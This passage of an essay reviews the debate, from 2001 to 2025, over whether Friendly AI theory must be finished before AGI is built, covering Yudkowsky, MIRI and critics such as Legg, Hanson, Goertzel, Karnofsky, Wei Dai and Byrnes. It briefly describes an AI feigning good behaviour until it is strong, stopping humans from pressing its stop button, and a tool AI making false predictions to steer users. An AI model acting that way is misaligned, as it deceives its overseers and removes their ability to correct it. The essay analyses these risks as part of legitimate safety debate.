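This arithmetic holds only if the average stays the same. If improvements get harder to find, the average falls and the process may stall. Yudkowsky did not prove that this would not happen. He thought large jumps were probable, and that it was prudent to assume them because a design that can survive a sudden jump can also survive a slow climb. He took the same attitude to the AI's power, arguing that if an AI would hurt people once it had magic, its design is wrong, whether or not it ever gets magic. But a team that plans for a sudden jump cannot count on learning from a slow climb. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his opinions, he put the start of the rapid rise at, or probably well before, the point where an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory.

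Yudkowsky loosely divided failures into two kinds. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the AI does what they built it to do, but that is the wrong thing. His example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to bring about his favourite political system, such as communism or libertarianism. The programmer wants people to be happy, which is a value, and predicts that the political system will make them so, which is a factual belief that may be false. If he makes the political system the AI's goal, the AI will keep pursuing it even after learning that it makes people miserable. It is better to give the AI the end and let it work out the means, although the programmer could be wrong about the end too.

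To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky told a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly even on photographs they had held back for testing, but it was useless to the army. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. An AI might go wrong in the same way if its programmers trained it to make people smile. While it was weak, the easiest way to get smiles might be to help people, but once it was powerful, it might be easier to cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Tests on the weak version would have revealed nothing wrong, so Yudkowsky did not think that builders could rely on testing.

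He also sorted plans for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate. Plans that need everyone are hopeless, because a single defector can ruin them. Plans that need a majority, such as most voters or most countries, sometimes succeed but take decades. Other plans need only one group with enough talent, determination and money. A majority could be enough for AI if the first powerful AI could not do catastrophic damage on its own. Most researchers would then copy designs that had proved safe, and the well-behaved AIs could keep the others in check. But if the first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity, the group that builds it has to know how to make it Friendly, no matter how responsibly most researchers behave.

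Yudkowsky doubted that somebody could simply pay to have the theory worked out faster. If the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for research on Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. Few would care about the problem, and the money would produce a mass of false solutions. He did want more funding, mainly as multi-year grants for young scientists who were already interested. He had a similar view of AGI research in general. When a commenter on the 2008 post asked whether $100 billion a year would get anywhere, he answered that it "could slow down progress quite a bit".

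He also did not think that anyone could add Friendliness to a finished AI at the last moment. Neural networks were opaque, and programs produced by simulated evolution did not exactly follow their designers' intended goals. He feared that researchers would develop powerful, mature techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work. This has partly happened, since today's most capable systems are neural networks and are still largely opaque. People disagree about whether building a Friendly AI would mean redoing that work.

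### The argument put together

An online reader of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* went through its 44 pages looking for the argument and could not find "anything much like" it. The complaint is reasonable. The premises are all there in Yudkowsky's writing, but they come from different texts:

1. *Sooner or later someone will build an AI that can improve itself, whatever careful people decide.* In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that if most countries banned AI, growing computer power would still bring it within reach of other countries, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".
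2. *Most possible AIs would not have goals that are good for people.* This comes from the 2008 chapter, with its map of possible minds.
3. *An AI could go from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.* The chapter supports this with the comparison to a chain reaction.
4. *After that, nobody could correct its goals.* Yudkowsky was already saying this in 2001, when he wrote that a superhuman unfriendly AI would probably mean total loss even if its makers kept it in a basement with no internet connection.
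5. *Before that, good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals.* The chapter has the story of the tanks, and the Institute's summary of 2010 adds that an AI might behave well on purpose until it was strong.
6. *The builders therefore have to know that the goals are right before they start the AI, and only a theory can tell them.* The demand for knowledge comes from *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, and the role of theory from the chapter's comparison with engineering.
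7. *The theory will take a long time, and nobody can buy it quickly or add it at the end.* This is also from the chapter.

*Conclusion: people must finish the theory before anyone builds such an AI, so they should start now.*

The urgency comes from the claim that Friendly AI theory will take a long time to develop. If it took a month, people could wait to start until an AI was nearly ready.

The conclusion also goes further than Yudkowsky's 2002 vow not to proceed without knowing that it was safe. He could keep that vow whatever anyone else did, but the theory-first requirement applies to everyone and could fail even if he kept it. The deadline, B in the earlier notation, depends on whichever group builds AI first, and that group may never have heard of Friendly AI.

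### What the Institute kept in 2010

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and colleagues kept nearly all the premises, including that the rise would probably be fast, but did not ask for a finished theory before anyone built AGI.

Yudkowsky and colleagues described what a Friendly AI theory might guarantee. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, researchers might be able to prove what an AI is trying to do without proving that it will succeed. A few toy versions already existed on paper, including the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested gradually extending such models to more realistic conditions. They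 listed this work alongside several other projects, including copying the brains of people with known motives, modelling the risks, and improving international cooperation.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also wrote that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI got closer. This is hard to reconcile with *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky said that delaying the research would not make Friendliness any easier. It also weakens the case for finishing early, because some of the most useful research may only be possible in the last few years before the deadline. He and his colleagues concluded that people should work first on whatever would bring growing benefits over time, which is a good reason to start early but doesn't show that anyone can finish early. The lack of a demand that everyone else wait may not show a change of mind, though, because the paper was a short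 introduction meant to attract collaborators, and such a demand would not have helped with that.

### Does a fatal error call for a complete theory?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "a mistake would be fatal" to "the theory must be complete". One of Yudkowsky's own examples from 2001 shows the gap. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists took seriously the possibility that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Settling the question required a calculation of whether a reaction could sustain itself in air, not a complete theory of nuclear physics. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller published such a calculation in 1946, showing that it could not. People who face a fatal mistake need to know enough to rule out that mistake. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the physicists had equations for what they feared, whereas nobody has equations for an AI's goals.

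Samantha Atkins, a commenter on the 2008 post, asked whether any human could be 100% certain that an AI design would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky answered that he was not aiming for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant in the design, a mathematical proof that the AI had this property at the start, assuming its chips worked properly, and a formal account of what would happen when the AI modified itself. This would be a complete theory of one design, which is far less than a complete theory of minds or of morality. But the proof would show only that the AI fits the statement of Friendliness, so if that statement were wrong, even a perfect proof would result in a philosophical failure.

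The builders could instead design the AI to correct the statement, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001. They could then leave much of the moral theory unfinished, but they would still have to finish the part about correction first, and they would get only one attempt at it. Yudkowsky warned that if an AI cannot represent the idea of a flaw in its own structure, nobody will be able to fix that flaw later.

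Waiting for even this smaller theory can be a mistake if waiting is also dangerous. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, replied to the post that a cautious group would probably not be first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful group could build an AI today with a 50% chance that it would be good, and that two more years of theory would raise this to 70%. Suppose also that a careless group has a 40% chance of finishing in the meantime, and that its AI would have only a 5% chance of being good. If the careful group waits, the overall chance of a good AI is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5%, or 44%, so it should build today. If the chance of being overtaken is only 20%, and a mistake would be just as fatal, waiting gives 57%, so the group should wait.

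Yudkowsky answers that a group without a theory has no basis for the 50% estimate. "If you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance", he wrote. The true figure might be 1%, in which case the careless group's chance would hardly be higher. Waiting would then give about a 42% chance of success, even with a 40% chance of being overtaken, while building today would give 1%.

The argument depends on how much safety an unfinished theory provides. When Yudkowsky advised companies in 2001, he thought that a tenth of the work on content would bring nine-tenths of the benefit. If that is right, a group in a race should at some point stop working on the theory and build, even though the theory is incomplete. By 2008 he thought the target was so small that nearly every attempt without the full theory would miss it, in which case the group should finish the theory before building.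 His reasons were that human values are complicated and that most possible minds don't share them. These are good reasons to expect a blind guess to fail, but they don't show how close to the target a group with half a theory would come.

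## What did critics say at the time, and how were they answered?

Most of the main critics between 2008 and 2013 objected to trying to work out a theory of Friendliness before there was an AI to study. They doubted that anyone could finish the theory that early, or that it would deserve much trust without being tested. The main critics did not claim that advanced AI would be safe.

### Legg's objection

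Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. If he was right, the theorists would finish after that AGI was built, however carefully they worked.

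Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome. A team that skips the work on Friendliness will end up with a different AI, so skipping it isn't a quicker way to a good one.

Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness problems are AGI problems. He thought "do the right thing" described the whole AI, not a module that somebody could add to it. Anyone working on Friendliness was therefore designing an AGI, but with many unstable designs ruled out. This partly answers Legg's worry about working without a design, but it doesn't address the question of time, as Legg pointed out. Yudkowsky's was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Someone else in the thread concluded "then we're all doomed," while Legg concluded that the group's work was unlikely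 to affect the future of humanity.

Yudkowsky also wrote that a researcher has to completely ignore rivals and time pressure to see what the problem requires. This is an odd defence of a plan that fails if somebody else finishes first, though it may be good advice about how to think.

Legg's policy was to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, because it was likely to be the one that mattered. He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would. He asked Nesov to describe a case in which Nesov would want to follow a different policy.

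Nesov replied that safety is a very small target, so a design that is slightly off misses it completely. But if people knew that a plan had even a 1% chance of success, he was willing to call it a Friendly AI design, though perhaps not a very good one, and to use it if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. He would even accept superintelligent clusters of lobsters if they would work. He also had no objection to a team taking someone's AGI design and making it Friendly, as long as nobody switched it on in the meantime. On this view, the theory can be incomplete, but it has to be good enough for people to know roughly how likely a design is to succeed.

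### Comparing the two routes

Two years later the argument came up again on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Someone recalled Legg's objection and complained that the Institute had never given a good argument against it. A commenter in the same discussion wrote the choice down as a comparison of probabilities:

P(W | F) × P(G | W, F) against P(W | O) × P(G | W, O)

W means the careful group wins the race to build an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from all later ones. G means people can use this AI to achieve a good outcome. F is the route of formalising Friendliness, and O is some other promising route. Each side is the chance of winning multiplied by the chance that a win turns out well.

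The commenter thought that formalising Friendliness made winning many orders of magnitude less likely, and that a win by a good alternative route had more than a 1% chance of turning out well. If both estimates are right, the alternative is better. Even a perfect theory could only raise the chance that a win turns out well from 1% to 100%, and that hundredfold gain cannot make up for a chance of winning that is a thousand times lower.

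The invented numbers below show how the answer changes with the estimates.

| Situation | Formalising: win × good | Other route: win × good | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising is extremely slow | 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% | 20% × 1% = 0.2% | Other |
| Formalising is fairly slow | 5% × 90% = 4.5% | 20% × 1% = 0.2% | Formalising |
| Formalising is fairly slow, and other safeguards often work | 5% × 90% = 4.5% | 20% × 30% = 6% | Other |
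| Formalising is extremely slow, and other safeguards almost never work | 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% | 20% × 0.01% = 0.002% | Formalising |

The Institute's defenders mostly argued for something like the last row. One argued that most possible minds don't share human values, and the commenter replied that programmers don't pick minds at random. Defenders would have to show that bugs would be so severe and go unnoticed for so long that safeguards such as human supervision and an emergency stop button would fail more than 99% of the time. Somebody answered that an AI with goals would make sure nobody pressed the button, which is a reason to distrust the button but doesn't establish a 99% failure rate. Another defender didn't expect formalising to succeed either. He suspected that everybody was probably going to die, and thought this even more likely if "some fool" invented an AGI before there was a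 proven theory.

The commenter also left out what happens when the careful group loses. Suppose a rival's AI has a 0.5% chance of being good. The totals for the first row become about 0.59% with formalising and 0.6% without, almost a tie. If publishing the careful group's theory doubles the rival's chance to 1%, formalising leads by about 1.1% to 0.6%, even though the group wins only one time in a thousand. People who expect to lose the race may therefore still have a good reason to work on the theory if the winners would use it, which is close to what Legg wanted.

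### Would one project leave everyone else behind?

Robin Hanson questioned whether there would be a single winner. He disputed the premise that an AI could go from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008.

Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

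The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was far ahead of everybody else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. He asked why anyone who would not expect UberTool to take over the world should expect it of a small team of AIs or a single AI.

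Yudkowsky pointed to human brains, which did take over. He attributed the difference largely to what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. A better computer mouse doesn't give its inventor a better brain, but an AI that improves its own code may become a better programmer. Hanson was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with tools do.

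Yudkowsky's answer shows that Engelbart is an imperfect precedent, but it doesn't settle how fast an AI could improve itself. An AI might still need those thousands of small insights, and it would have to find them faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report on it in 2013.

Hanson also proposed a different remedy. He listed conditions that let one competitor pull away, such as a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaked information and shared standards. He said people who fear a single winner should encourage the second kind. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, but he objected when Hanson used "unfriendly" to mean that one competitor dominates the others, because a mind more powerful than all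 its rivals could still be Friendly if it had good goals. By the same reasoning, evenly matched AIs could all have bad goals, so keeping them level might give people more time to work on the theory but would not replace it.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, another critic, was himself trying to build an AGI. He had held the title of director of research at the Institute while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he was still an adviser to the Institute. A number of people influenced by the Institute had told him they hoped his project would fail because it might kill everybody. In October 2010 he responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which explained why he was carrying on. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely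 to end the human race.

He could not find a clear argument for this claim, so he assembled one from what he had read and heard. He found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random would not care about people. He was much less convinced that human values are fragile, since they have changed a great deal over time and take many forms. He thought a sudden rise to superhuman intelligence was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point.

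A reader on LessWrong replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about values. The main worry was that programmers would find it very hard to give an AI roughly human values at all, not that an AI with those values would drift away from them. This correction is fair, because human values may be robust when parents pass them on to children and still be hard to write into a program. But the reply did not defend the premise of a sudden takeoff, which Goertzel's plan depended on rejecting.

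He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists might revise the laws the proof relied on, and nobody knew how to turn an everyday word like "safety" into a goal precise enough for a proof. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable.

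In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) wrote that the idea that he was using mathematical proof to escape uncertainty was a caricature, possibly invented by Goertzel. As in 2008, he was not aiming for certainty. He thought an AI might work if programmers could prove that its self-modification was stable, and that doom was guaranteed if they used no proofs at all. He also thought most of the safety had to come from proving the right thing.

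Yudkowsky's reply answers the objection about physics, since he was not promising certainty. But it makes Goertzel's complaint about vague goals more serious, because it depends mostly on the step that Goertzel thought nobody could make precise. It also gives no reason to think a practical AGI would be predictable enough for the proof.

Goertzel instead proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Scientists would develop a theory from the results in the usual way. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

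Goertzel's plan still puts the theory before the deadline, because he wanted it finished before people decided whether to create anything capable of a sudden takeoff. He only denied that the theory had to come before AGI. His plan is safe if people can recognise the last system they can correct, but the Institute's supporters feared that people would be unable to correct one of the robot butlers.

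He also thought waiting was harmful, since people were dying every day of diseases that an advanced AGI could help cure. He was unwilling to halt development until someone had settled what he called "ill-defined, likely-unsolvable theoretical/philosophical issues".

Goertzel named Bostrom, Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil among the thinkers who knew the Institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. Readers on LessWrong asked for a reference for the claim about Bostrom. One noted that everybody agreed Bostrom urged caution, but the readers wanted to know whether he thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race unless the theory came first.

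The Institute took Goertzel seriously. Its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a published exchange with him in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts from the points on which the two agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. One reader was puzzled that Goertzel called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value, yet did not see why his project alarmed anyone. But Goertzel had already said in 2010 that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

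### Karnofsky's review

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012) why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

Karnofsky most directly attacked the premise that the builders could use a theory to establish that their AI's goals were right. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the Institute's AI would be Friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He thought the project might fail technically or philosophically, in Yudkowsky's terms, or the AI's picture of the world might have a flaw that showed up only after it had changed the world substantially. He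 borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, a regular critic of the Institute's plans, who had pointed out that cryptographers often publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong. Karnofsky believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that here people would be staking everything on an untested theory.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He thought the complexity of human values was finite, as was the number of subtle traps. A reader was less sure, and mentioned that someone had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs together. Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky had given little support for so high an estimate of the risk. But Yudkowsky also said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, and a deadline removes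 both of those conditions.

Muehlhauser answered more simply that people who try to build a Friendly AI have at least some chance of succeeding, while those who don't try have almost none. By this reasoning, even a 90% risk is worth taking if every alternative is worse. So the argument turned to whether there was a safer alternative, and Karnofsky thought there was.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it and leaves the user to decide. Google Maps is a tool, since it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a tool AGI could help people solve Friendliness, and might make all the earlier theory pointless. Like Good in 1965, he expected the machine to help with the problem of control, so he did not think the theory had to come first.

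Yudkowsky replied that people would often be unable to check a superhuman tool's suggestions. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, biologists might not even be able to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. If its programmers therefore scored its plans by how good the user thought the results would be, the tool might make a false prediction to get the user to bring about what it counted as a good outcome. Somebody would need to understand such traps before building the tool, which Yudkowsky thought would take the same specialists as building an agent. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world.

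Karnofsky had already considered the race for power and thought it weakened the Institute's case. He reasoned that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent to beat a rival would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would be a more sensible way to stop such people. Even a theory finished before the deadline would fail if the people building the AI ignored it, and neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser really answered this objection.

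In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky made his proposal more concrete. He supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal AI. The program would work out the best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, but never carry it out. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, then carry out the plans themselves, and automate more of the process once the program had proved reliable. Karnofsky preferred this because it would allow "experiment- rather than theory-based development".

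Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew how to give AIXI such a task. It predicts what it will sense next by combining a huge number of possible programs, and its programmers don't know what anything inside those programs refers to. They could program it to maximise a signal it receives, but not to bring about anything in the outside world. Even in Life, a very simple simulated universe, nobody could program such a system to make gliders (small moving patterns) rather than to maximise a signal.

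This is a good reply about AIXI, but it applies much less to other designs. Programmers have since trained language models that answer questions usefully without first solving the problem of the gliders, which supports Karnofsky's view. They have also quickly turned those models into agents, much as Muehlhauser expected his seventh team to do.

Karnofsky's remaining objection was to starting so early. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. More specialised AI might change the world so much that the old theory no longer applied. He had compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, suggested work on "tripwires",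 hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it started to behave unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

Muehlhauser answered that Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of a Friendly AI team. Its members would become experts on how AI designs affect the things people value, and part of their job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than blindly develop one approach for thirty years. He also thought the case for having such experts did not depend on a sudden takeoff. Machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do them as people would like, and the research needed to improve the odds that they did could take a long time.

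This is a reasonable case for paying specialists to start now, but it also weakens the requirement that the theory come first. An institute can have experts ready before anyone builds an AGI and still not have finished the theory.

### The plan in 2013

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala took up Legg's objection again in January 2013, in a LessWrong post called *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They expected that a team willing to use messy, imperfect methods would beat one waiting for a perfect theory. They wanted the Institute to work on safety measures for the imperfect AIs that such a team would build.

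These critics disputed the assumption that the people with the theory would also be the first to build an AGI. Yudkowsky's answer to Legg suggests a possible reply. If Friendliness problems are AGI problems, solving them should also teach the theorists how to build an AGI, and they might catch up with their rivals. But this works only if working out the theory first is the quickest way to build one, and training neural networks later turned out to be quicker.

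## Who was supposed to build Friendly AI before the deadline?

For more than a decade, the Singularity Institute planned to build the first Friendly AI itself. In 2013 it changed its bylaws so that it would do this only "as necessary", and by January 2024 its main aim was to get governments to stop everyone from building AI smarter than people. Wei Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the original plan was bad even given what people knew at the time.

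### "Someone is us"

Finishing the theory before the deadline does no good if the people who build the first uncorrectable AI ignore it, as Karnofsky pointed out in 2012. The theorists can avoid this problem by building that AI themselves, which the Institute set out to do.

The Institute's first mission, in 2000, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The quotation comes from a chronology that a commenter on Wei Dai's post generated with Perplexity, an AI research tool, so it would be weak evidence alone. But Yudkowsky described the mission similarly in a video online by 2011. He said that, as a research fellow, he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He gave the reasoning behind the Institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

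Yudkowsky didn't expect a small charity to succeed in persuading a larger AI project to use its theory, which gave the charity a reason to build Friendly AI itself. On 27 October 2013, he and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said there that he had never had much hope of taking results to some random AGI project thirty years later. In his view, the builders did not have to be MIRI, but they had to care about Friendliness from the start. This fits his warning in 2008 that nobody could add Friendliness to a finished AI at the last moment.

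Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should build anything. In early 2013 he and Yudkowsky agreed on a compromise, which he described in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). MIRI's mission was now to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. It would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build one but did not rule it out. The compromise left the old plan almost intact for anyone who, like Yudkowsky, expected most other projects to be careless.

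MIRI also cut back its public outreach that year and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI. In MIRI's transcript of the October conversation, a speaker, evidently Muehlhauser, said that somebody had to start making technical progress "since no one else will". He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work.

### A smaller AI

Over the next few years MIRI changed its mind about what kind of AI somebody should build first. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was for what people at MIRI later called a "sovereign", an AI that would act on humanity's behalf over the long run. MIRI came to favor starting with a "task AI", which would do one limited job and leave the rest of the future to people. A commenter on Wei Dai's post tentatively dated the switch to around 2016, and according to the chronology, Yudkowsky was writing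 about task AIs in June 2015.

By the chronology's account, MIRI set out the new plan in a fundraising post of November 2017. In order of time, it went roughly like this:

1. A careful project, with good security, builds a "minimal aligned AGI" that has only the abilities it needs for the job.
2. People use this AGI to develop a technology that ends the immediate danger from other AIs.
3. Humanity has a stable period in which to think about the long-run future.

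People at MIRI called the decisive step a "pivotal act". Their examples included running computer copies of human minds at high speed and preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

The plan greatly reduced how much theory had to be finished before the deadline. The builders would still need to know how to make a powerful AI do a limited job safely, and Wei Dai thought they would also depend on some philosophy, such as decision theory. But they would not have to settle what humanity should want before switching the AI on. People could work on that during the stable period, with no deadline.

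Yudkowsky admitted in his article on task AIs that the owners of a limited AI would be tempted to abuse it for as long as they used it, while the builders of a sovereign would be tempted mostly during its construction. Wei Dai also doubted that anyone had a good task for a task AI. If the AI burned all the graphics processors that AI companies use, he wrote, the companies would start making new ones the next day. He knew that Yudkowsky had a different, secret task in mind, but thought it probably had similar problems.

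From 2018, MIRI kept most of its new research confidential. According to the chronology, MIRI announced in December 2020 that it had made limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and began looking for other plans.

### Asking governments to stop

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and published the new plan in January 2024 as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also planned to explain its views to the public and continue some research, but it expected policy and communications to be "a higher priority for MIRI than research going forward".

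In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) said it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop work on the most capable AI systems for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made such an effort.

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a restrictive treaty to be difficult to enforce, so they tried to finish the theory sooner. MIRI now tried to postpone the deadline instead. It still wanted the theory to come first, so it wanted the halt to last until people understood the subject far better and had good grounds for confidence. But it now wanted governments to impose that requirement on everyone, and it no longer planned to build the AI itself before the deadline.

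### Wei Dai's five reasons

Wei Dai suggested in 2004 that the Institute might do more good by warning people about unsafe AI. He also wanted it to study human cognition and plan for intelligence amplification (making people smarter). Twenty years later the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, had made warnings one of its main activities.

He went back to the old debate because he thought MIRI had abandoned its plan for too narrow a reason. MIRI had decided that alignment was too difficult, and a company that thinks alignment is easy can still adopt the same plan. Wei Dai gave five objections that he thought would apply even if alignment were fairly easy:

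1. MIRI relied on its own new or controversial metaethics, a theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.
2. A small team was unlikely to find every important safety problem in time and explain it clearly enough for people to act on it.
3. If everything else went well, a small group would at some point have the power to change the world or destroy it.
4. Most people would not have trusted such a group if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to break some widely held ethical rules.
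5. The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention or resources.

He argued that a small team might always miss something, so even if there were no hidden traps, it could never have good enough reason to believe this to justify pressing the launch button. A sensible team would therefore never press it, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that did press it would be reckless.

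Research by a team that never launches anything isn't necessarily pointless, because other people might use it. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper, had argued in an earlier debate that one purpose of a small team was to have people who could stop when they could not show that a design was safe, and MIRI did eventually stop.

Whether launching is reckless also depends on how bad the alternative is, as Legg had argued in 2008. A commenter similarly argued that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first.

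Wei Dai answered that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. In a hypothetical race where each of two teams gives its own AI a 60% chance of being good and its rival's AI a 5% chance, both teams will hurry, and at least one of them is badly wrong. This is a serious problem for the policy, because a team in a race cannot easily get a neutral opinion of its own work.

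He was willing to consider launching an AI after thousands of first-rate researchers had examined its design for years or decades, as cryptographers do with new codes. Even that would not rule out mistakes, and he repeated the point about faulty security proofs that Karnofsky had borrowed from him in 2012. The commenter replied that this argument proves too much, since experts can still make systems that are probably quite secure, at least against certain kinds of attack. That is true, but cryptographers rely heavily on criticism from outsiders, and MIRI's plan needed speed and secrecy.

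Wei Dai thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for building a safe AI had fallen far short of working. Dai wrote that if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion about his own 1997 designs.

### Would any other builder have been better?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, volunteered to argue the other side and described his comment as about 75% his honest opinion. He thought people had almost no hope of avoiding the first four faults. In his view, superintelligence mostly requires ideas rather than huge amounts of computing power, and people are already finding those ideas, so somebody will build it eventually.

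Byrnes asked readers to imagine that the AI was built by an international public body modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that many European countries share. That body would still rely on its own metaethics, miss hidden safety problems, leave some of its staff in a position to seize enormous power, and expose the world to a risk that most people had not accepted. If it waited for everyone to agree, somebody else would build the AI first. Byrnes thought a public project might be fairer, but he expected the outcome to be no better than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010, and probably much worse.

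Byrnes is right that faults shared by every alternative do not count against a plan, but a fault can be worse in one plan than in another. A public project could let many more people look for mistakes than a small secretive team, and Byrnes gave little reason to expect a worse result from it. He also compared MIRI only with other builders, while Wei Dai wanted people to pause or slow down. Byrnes favoured delay too, but did not expect it to last. If he is wrong about computing power, a long delay becomes more realistic, because governments can find large data centres more easily than they can stop people having ideas.

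Byrnes separately answered the charge that MIRI had started a race. He distinguished trying to build a Friendly AI from telling everyone how important superintelligence was. Yudkowsky did both, but Byrnes doubted that the plan to build one had much effect on anyone else. He guessed that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had expected MIRI to fail to build a powerful AI, and so had no reason to race against it. He thought the publicity might well have brought superintelligence closer, but that it had also helped create the field of alignment.

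This is a strong reply, and an awkward one for Wei Dai, who in 2004 had asked for more publicity about the dangers. If the warnings attracted the competitors, his strategy might have attracted them too.

### Making people cleverer first

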